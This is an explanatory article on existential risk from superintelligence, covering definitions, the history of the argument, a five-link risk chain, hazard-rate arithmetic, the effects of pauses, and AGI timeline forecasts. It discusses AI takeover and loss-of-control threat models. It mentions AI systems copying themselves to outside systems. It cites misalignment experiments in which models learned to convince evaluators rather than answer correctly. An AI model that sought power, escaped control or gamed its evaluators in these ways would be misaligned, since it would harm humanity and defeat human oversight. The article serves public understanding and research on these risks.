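# Existential risk from superintelligence when its timing and effects are uncertain

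## What is claimed and what is uncertain about it

Existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility that AI far more capable than humans ends human civilisation or permanently takes control of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, states the strongest form of this claim in *The Problem* (2024). Its researchers believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly the field's current understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

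Many experts reject some part of this. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three camps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The extinction camp expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then either die out or survive without power. The dominance camp expects equally powerful AI equally soon, but thinks its builders will keep control of it and so gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The replacement camp doubts that AI will become that powerful. It expects AI to take over much of the work people do, but not to enable one state to defeat all others or to end civilisation. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe from superintelligence, so much of the argument depends on definitions.

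### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure it against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and tests AI systems on tasks adapted from the tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old. GPT-5's scores varied widely between domains, from full marks in mathematics to none for storing new long-term memories.

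*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all such definitions of AGI on the grounds that human cognition is not general. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. This disagreement affects forecasts because two forecasters who expect the same machines can give different years for AGI if they define it differently.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition leaves open whether an AI that reasons better than every general could also win a war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a broader definition that includes economic and military capacities, so any AI that meets it is powerful.

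An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the chance of one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three such outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Extinction** means that no human being is left alive. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of it. People live scattered across the globe and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what kills the survivors.
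- **Irreversible civilisational collapse** leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. Centuries of ruin followed by recovery would not qualify.
- **Permanent disempowerment** means that humans lose, for good, the ability to steer their own future. It could happen to a population that is healthy, numerous and rich. Handing decisions to machines is not enough to count; people must also have lost every realistic way of taking those decisions back.

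"Loss of control" is a looser term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit, applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Humanity could recover if regaining control were costly but possible, so loss of control is not always an existential catastrophe. It is also not always an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it.

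Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both failures are harmless in the laboratory. Whether a much more capable misaligned AI would seek power is a separate and contested question.

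### Where the claim came from

The statistician Irving John Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument implies that machine intelligence would increase but not how quickly, since each generation might be much harder to improve on than the one before.

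Good was hopeful, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Müller 2020, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen, and he expected it to transform society in an "unimaginable way" (quoted in the online archive organism.earth).

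The modern claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It first discusses the speed of an intelligence explosion, then "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, and then has a chapter headed "Is the default outcome doom?". The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book (2014) makes the central comparison, with gorillas. Humans owe their position to cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way, though humans have the advantage, which gorillas lacked, of making the first move.

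Bostrom's argument depends on the further premise that great intelligence does not bring benevolence. Müller notes a contrary Kantian tradition in ethics, according to which better reasoners should better understand what is moral and act on it. He also criticizes Bostrom for seeming to treat intelligence as a single scale that ranks every agent. The uneven scores that Hendrycks and colleagues measured partly support this criticism, although a system could have very uneven abilities and still surpass people in all of them. Müller nonetheless thinks the subject is worth discussing even for someone who finds the scenario very unlikely, because that person may be wrong and the stakes are very high.

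On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Keeping the statement short helped, because people who agreed on little else could sign it, but it gives no date, mechanism or probability. It is good evidence that leading figures in AI take the risk seriously, but only weak evidence of how large the risk is.

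*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, argues that attention to extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments and industry should confront the threat to human existence as well as misuse and misinformation. The two sides disagree about priorities, and either could be right however large the risk of extinction is.

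The claim that superintelligence is distant has become harder to defend. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Leading systems still failed at some tasks that seem simple, such as counting the objects in an image. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

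### The claim as a chain of five links

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming so powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare people, or people reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals.

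Two premises are too few to show where ignorance about dates matters and where ignorance about consequences does. A finer division has five links.

| Link | What has to be true | Depends mainly on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Someone builds superintelligence | Timing | Scientific barriers, or a ban that holds |
| Unreadiness | It comes before people can align it, control it and govern its use | Timing | Safety methods and institutions mature first |
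| Power | Its cognitive abilities become power in the world | Effects | Shortage of resources, access or human cooperation |
| Misdirection | The power is misaligned, or people misuse it or fight over it | Effects | Benign goals, reliable detection, restraint among states |
| Irreversibility | Humanity cannot undo the harm | Effects | Survivors rebuild, or people regain control |

The claim that the world will be unready for superintelligence means that superintelligence will arrive before adequate safeguards do. Both dates are unknown, and even a distant arrival would not be reassuring if the safeguards took longer.

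An AI's power depends on its setting as well as its capability. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Bengio and colleagues name three relevant features of that setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself or copy itself to outside systems, whereas a customer-service chatbot could not. The people who deploy these systems control much of this, and competition pushes them towards wider access and fewer safeguards.

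The three camps disagree about specific links in the argument. The replacement camp doubts that superintelligence would be as powerful as claimed, and often expects it to arrive later as well. The dominance camp accepts the claims about arrival and power, and its concern about misdirection is who would control the system. The extinction camp accepts every link and thinks misdirection would likely take the form of misalignment.

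If the chain were the only route to disaster, the probability of disaster would be the product of the five links' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links hold. Someone who gives every link 80% gets about 33%, while someone who gives every link 50% gets about 3%, so moderate disagreement about each link produces a tenfold disagreement about the result. Each estimate has to take the earlier links into account because the links have common causes. For example, a sudden arrival of superintelligence makes unreadiness far more likely.

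Other routes exist, however. People could do enormous damage with AI well short of superintelligence, and control could also slip away by degrees. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive path, an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller AI-induced harms erode economic and political structures until some trigger brings irreversible collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki provide the bookkeeping for this. Let C be a civilisation-scale disaster that AI brings about, and let Q be the probability that humanity, given C, avoids all three existential outcomes. Then

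P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that C has a probability of 10% and Q is 90%. The first term is then 1%. Someone who also assigns 5% to gradual disempowerment without any such disaster has a total of 6%, most of it from a path with no dramatic event. Leaving out the last term means assuming it is zero.

### Not knowing when and not knowing what

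It is possible to know a lot about an event's effects without knowing when it will happen. Seismologists cannot name the year of the next great earthquake on a well-studied fault, but engineers know fairly well what the shaking will do to a bridge. Uncertainty about timing is also easier to handle than uncertainty about effects, since one can spread probability over the coming years and revise it as they pass. The uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is partly of this kind. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

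Claims about power, misdirection and irreversibility are uncertain because there are no earlier superintelligences from which to estimate a frequency. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People also disagree about whether superintelligence would raise or lower existential risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes the argument that humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that superintelligence is more likely to prevent self-destruction than to cause it. Evidence about present systems has grown, but Bengio and colleagues still judge it insufficient to show whether and how those systems' abilities and tendencies would scale into loss of control.

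Uncertainty about timing and uncertainty about effects also make each other worse. A predicted date means little until people agree on what event it refers to, as the dispute over AGI shows. The effects in turn depend on the date, because the same machine could arrive when tested safeguards exist, when none do, or after society has come to rely on AI for everything. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The danger of waiting depends on how soon the machine could arrive.

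## How an unknown arrival date enters an estimate of risk

It is possible to estimate the risk from superintelligence without knowing when it will arrive. One spreads probability over the possible periods, judges how dangerous arrival would be in each of them, and adds up the results:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(arrival in period i) × P(catastrophe given arrival in period i)

The second factor, the conditional risk, combines four of the five links in the chain (unreadiness, power, misdirection and irreversibility) into one number. Any chance that superintelligence never arrives adds nothing to the sum, and the formula leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI could cause.

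The numbers in this example are invented:

| Arrival | Probability of arrival | Catastrophe given arrival | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–29 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 2030–39 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2040 or later | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| All periods | 1.0 | | 0.23 |

The years 2027–29 account for less than a third of the probability of arrival but about half of the risk. Someone who prepared only for the 2030s, the most likely period, would be preparing for about a third of the risk.

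If the conditional risk were 0.2 in every period, the total would be 0.2 regardless of how likely each period was. In general, shifting probability from one period to another changes the total by the amount shifted times the difference between the two conditional risks. In the table, moving 0.1 from 2027–29 to 2040 or later lowers the total by 0.03. So two people can disagree by decades about timelines and still agree on the total risk, if they think the danger is the same whenever superintelligence comes.

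The conditional risk for a late date differs from the risk of deliberately delaying AI until then. Superintelligence might arrive in the 2040s because it needed several more scientific breakthroughs, or because a frightening accident led to a ban that somebody eventually broke. It could also be delayed on purpose. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. These histories would leave the world in very different conditions, and the risk figure for "2040 or later" averages over all of them.

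### What people mean by arrival

Both factors in the formula have to refer to the same event, and forecasters use many different ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six end points that people have in mind when they talk about timelines:

- someone develops an AI system with particular capabilities;
- AI takes over AI research and development, with humans effectively out of the loop;
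- the point of no return passes, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome;
- AI has some stated impact on the physical world;
- an AI takeover becomes visible, with AI systems clearly in charge;
- every human being is dead.

They could come in a different order, possibly years apart. Even the capability milestones are separated in time. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a worked example puts 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody slows down.

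For anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, the date that matters most is the point of no return. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) describes it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That might be the day a misaligned system goes into use, the day its training ends, or a time years earlier when less advanced systems set events on a harmful course. In practice, people would probably lose this ability gradually. The essay argues, though not conclusively by its own account, that this could well happen before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster than usual. If so, people who wait for economic statistics to confirm that AI is transforming the world could act too late.

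Even if a forecast of superintelligence is right, humans could also lose control some time after it arrives. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks experience, relationships and trust. He thinks it might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to match senior professionals, depending on the job.

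### The hazard rate

Three periods are a crude division of the future. A finer tool is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI development, gives a small example. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is

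1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

The answer is a little below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the world has survived the earlier months. The chance of surviving a very short time dt is 1 − (hazard × dt), and multiplying these chances together gives e^(−H), the chance of surviving the whole period. The correction is small here but grows with H. Over ten years at the same hazard, H = 1.2, so adding up the months would give an impossible 120%, while 1 − e^(−H) gives 70%.

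When the hazard changes over time, H is the area under its curve, and the average hazard can be misleading. The AI Futures Project's example has a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover during those 18 months at full speed, so H is about 1.39, an average of 0.077 a month. But Gan supposes that danger climbs steeply with capability, so the hazard starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. (The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it held at 1.20 for a month, the probability of takeover in that month would be 70%.) Someone living through the first year would see very little go wrong. Gan assumed this shape rather than measuring it, but in any account where more capable AI is more dangerous, the danger is concentrated late to some degree.

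### Why published figures do not compare

Assuming that any catastrophe would follow soon after arrival, the forecaster in the invented table could correctly give the risk as 12% by the end of 2029, 20% by the end of 2039, 23% overall, or 40% if superintelligence arrives before 2030. A reader who saw these figures in separate articles might think they came from different forecasters.

Some risk estimates have a deadline, such as "within ten years" or "by 2100". Others, including the 75%, depend on a condition that may not hold, such as "if nobody slows down". The same example puts the risk at around 40% if outside assessors review each company's safety case and the government caps the risk it may run. To get the chance of a takeover in the next ten years from these numbers, one also needs the chance that the dangerous period begins within ten years and the chance that governments step in.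 If both were 50%, which are also invented figures, the ten-year risk would be 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.40), or about 29%.

Gan notes that other people's estimates are lower than 75%, citing Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but measuring how much requires converting the figures to the same period, and the conversion depends on when superintelligence will arrive, which is itself in dispute. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, a 25% risk comes to about 3.6% per decade. A forecaster who expects superintelligence in the 2030s would put most of the 25% into that decade.

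Risk estimates can also refer to different events, because people use "doom" for different existential outcomes, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, with individual answers ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. When answers are that far apart, a few very high ones can pull the mean well above the median.

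Stating risk per company and per month can make a large total risk look small. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that each company should incur less than 1% existential risk a month. If three companies each ran a hazard of 0.01 a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard H would be 0.54, and the risk to the world would be about 42%.

### Whether a later arrival would be safer

In the invented table, the conditional risk falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the arrival date gets later. How much timelines matter depends on whether the real risk follows a similar pattern.

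Delaying superintelligence reduces risk only through what people do with the extra time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to AI timelines. A state risk builds up for as long as a vulnerable situation lasts, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Gan applies both to AI development, where running a model of a given capability adds risk every month and moving to a stronger model adds risk each time. A slower path takes the same steps but spends more months at each level of capability, so with nothing else changed it is slightly riskier.

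Extra time would be useful mainly for safety research. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), argues that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work, and that at each stage developers need enough progress to make sure the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power, cuts the later cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the risk falls from 75% to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, to reproduce the 40% in the AI Futures Project's example, so this result is not evidence that a pause would work so well. The model is more informative about how much a wasted pause would increase the risk. If researchers learned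 nothing in those 12 months, the risk would rise only from 75% to about 76%, because the systems in use at that stage are not yet very dangerous.

The calendar date may matter less than how long people have with systems that are nearly dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects moderate safety progress while researchers can study only the precursors of AGI. Once AGI exists, he expects some weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project also puts the most value on time late in AI development, partly because smarter AI can help with safety research. If this is right, arrival in 2045 after a sudden leap could be more dangerous than arrival in 2033 after a slow approach. According to Wiblin's summary, Ord argues that if AI accelerates capabilities research more than safety research,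 people will reach each level of capability less prepared, and they may skip the smaller accidents that would have prompted regulation.

Later arrival would also give institutions more time, though they might not use it well. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord imagines AI arriving in 2035 in a world where double-digit unemployment has made strict regulation politically possible. But by then China might also have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips, or moved ahead in making its own. People who warned about AI might have lost credibility because nothing had happened yet. Ord concludes that the world would be more different from today's, though not necessarily better prepared.

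The most concrete reason to expect conditional risk to rise is the growth of computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) stresses that the installed stock keeps growing during a slowdown, so developers have more computing power when they reach each later level of capability. Bostrom warns of an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms improve during a pause and AI then leaps forward when the pause ends, in a world that has had no practice with weaker systems. In Gan's model, however, the same growth makes delay safer. Computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The disagreement is over whether anything stops developers from using the surplus to go faster.

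Better algorithms pose a similar problem and are harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, someone with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress too, because algorithm research needs computing power for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

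Rivalry between states could get worse in the meantime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. The temptation to race grows as AGI appears closer. But Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so a race is not inevitable. Ord expects leaders to agree more easily once the danger is clear from existing systems.

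Even if waiting makes AI safer, humanity could destroy itself by other means in the meantime. Carlsmith assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year, roughly 10% a century, from existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would remove this risk entirely, a year of delay improves humanity's chance of survival only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. In the invented table, the risk falls from 0.4 around 2028 to 0.2 around 2035, which is nearly 3 percentage points a year and far more than needed. The case for a few well-used years of delay close to the dangerous threshold is therefore fairly strong, but the case that superintelligence would be safer in 2060 than in 2040, whatever happens in between, is much weaker.

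### Two inferences from an unknown date

An unknown arrival date does not by itself justify waiting to address the risk, though it is often given as a reason. Superintelligence could still arrive in the near years, which carry half the risk in the invented table. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares waiting to the behavior of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption. Waiting would make sense if early arrival were very improbable, or if people could prepare after the date became clear. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until the events are already happening, when only the crudest responses remain.

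In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to the general mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that long reasoning about the future drifts towards pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. Cowen's argument has some force against confident estimates of conditional risk, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence is far away.

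The probability that superintelligence will arrive soon has to be estimated from evidence about how fast AI is improving and what it still lacks. An unknown arrival date means only that it may arrive soon, which is consistent with a probability of 1% or 60%. Alexander suggests 50% for a statement about which one is totally uncertain, but applying that to both "superintelligence will arrive by 2035" and "superintelligence will arrive by 2055" leaves no probability for the twenty years in between.

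Until that evidence narrows the range of possible dates, it is unsafe to ignore either end. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback if they don't.

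## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

Forecasters mainly estimate when superintelligence will arrive by asking experts, extending a trend in what AI can do, or modeling how AI research will speed up as AI does more of it. Most forecasts give a date for an earlier milestone, such as AI that can do all the programming at an AI company, and then add an estimate of how long the remaining steps to superintelligence will take.

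### Surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has asked large numbers of AI researchers about AI timelines since 2016. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn the answers into a single curve. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then combines everyone's curves. Both steps require judgement calls, such as how to extend a curve beyond the last year the person mentioned and whether to combine the curves by mean or median.

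In the 2023 survey, the median date by which machines could outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date by which AI could fully automate every occupation was 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, since jobs consist of tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds that researchers' answers changed a great deal depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. It concludes that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

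Relying on surveys also assumes that people who build AI can predict its progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves one of the Millennium Prize problems.

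### Extrapolating a trend

The most widely used trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, called the system's time horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

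To turn this into a forecast, one takes the current horizon, chooses a doubling time and decides what horizon would count as arrival. The last choice is the hardest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who used to work at OpenAI, has asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough to automate coding, or whether it would take 100 years. According to Todd, AI reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, a simple extrapolation from there gives these dates:

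| Horizon that counts as arrival | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | early 2028 | late 2029 |
| One year of work | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 100 years of work | mid-2031 | mid-2035 |

The estimates in the table all use the same measurement, yet they differ by more than seven years. The trend could also slow if growth in chips, investment and energy supply slows. Or it may have to steepen at some point, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's date for automated coding was five years later if he assumed a steady doubling time than if he assumed a shrinking one.

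The horizon also depends on the tasks measured. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check with few resources than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a third to a half as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate in the table.

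Software may be a poor guide to other work as well. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found little sign of the surges that METR's results suggest, and much more sign of steady gains across many tasks at once. This suggests that a curve fitted to programming tasks may have the wrong shape for the rest of the economy. It is not evidence for slow progress, since AI's performance was already high and improving rapidly.

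A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids relying on one set of tasks by merging many benchmarks into one scale. But nobody knows what score would amount to AGI, let alone superintelligence. Forecasts based on AI revenue have the same weakness, because nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to either. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight but calls it a little silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

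The group prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 with a doubling time of five months, and thought full automation of coding would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The time remaining is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

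which gives May 2028. The method is only as good as the measurement of today's uplift. METR's experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the rest unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

### Models of automated research

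A simple extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Forecasters who want to include it build a model of the research process.

These models grew out of attempts to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used that approach to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that it will arrive in 2029, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2001 that it has an even chance of arriving by 2028. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system, allowed for improving algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. Later models added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research by automating a growing share of its tasks.

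The AI Futures Project's model bases its forecast on the measured performance of AI systems rather than on comparisons with the brain. It has three stages. The first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human researchers unnecessary. Its length depends mostly on how fast AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third ends with superintelligence. At each stage, the model uses computing power and human and AI labour to calculate how fast software improves. Repeating the simulation with many different parameter values produces a spread of dates.

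The group says that data support only some of those values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out possible shortages of training data, which could slow progress, and the automation of chip production, which could speed it up. The group's forecasters therefore adjust the model's output by hand before stating their own views.

### One group's forecasts from 2025 to 2026

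The AI Futures Project has published its reasoning at every step, so readers can see why its forecasts change. In April 2025 the group released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then progresses to superintelligence during 2027. In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Eli Lifland said that many people talked about AI takeover without working through what it would look like, and that the group wanted to do so.

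The scenario was close to what the forecasters thought most likely, but their median dates for AGI were later than 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The median can be several years later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than usual.

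| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Corrected model, slower progress |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
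| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The group's forecasts first moved to later dates. One version of the April 2025 model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, for January 2027, and the December 2025 model forecast it for December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimated effect of partial automation on research. The old model left out diminishing returns to research, and it had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from AI in the intermediate stages. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Revised parameter estimates added the remaining year. Only about seven months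 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected, so most of the shift came from the group correcting its own work.

Newspapers overstated how much later the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that several articles compared its old most likely date with the new model's median output. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, AI risk expert Malcolm Murray said that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI with many more practical skills.

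The forecasters were far less certain than these medians suggest. Around the turn of the year, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. Kokotajlo thought there was a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. In the scenario, the path from automated coding to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

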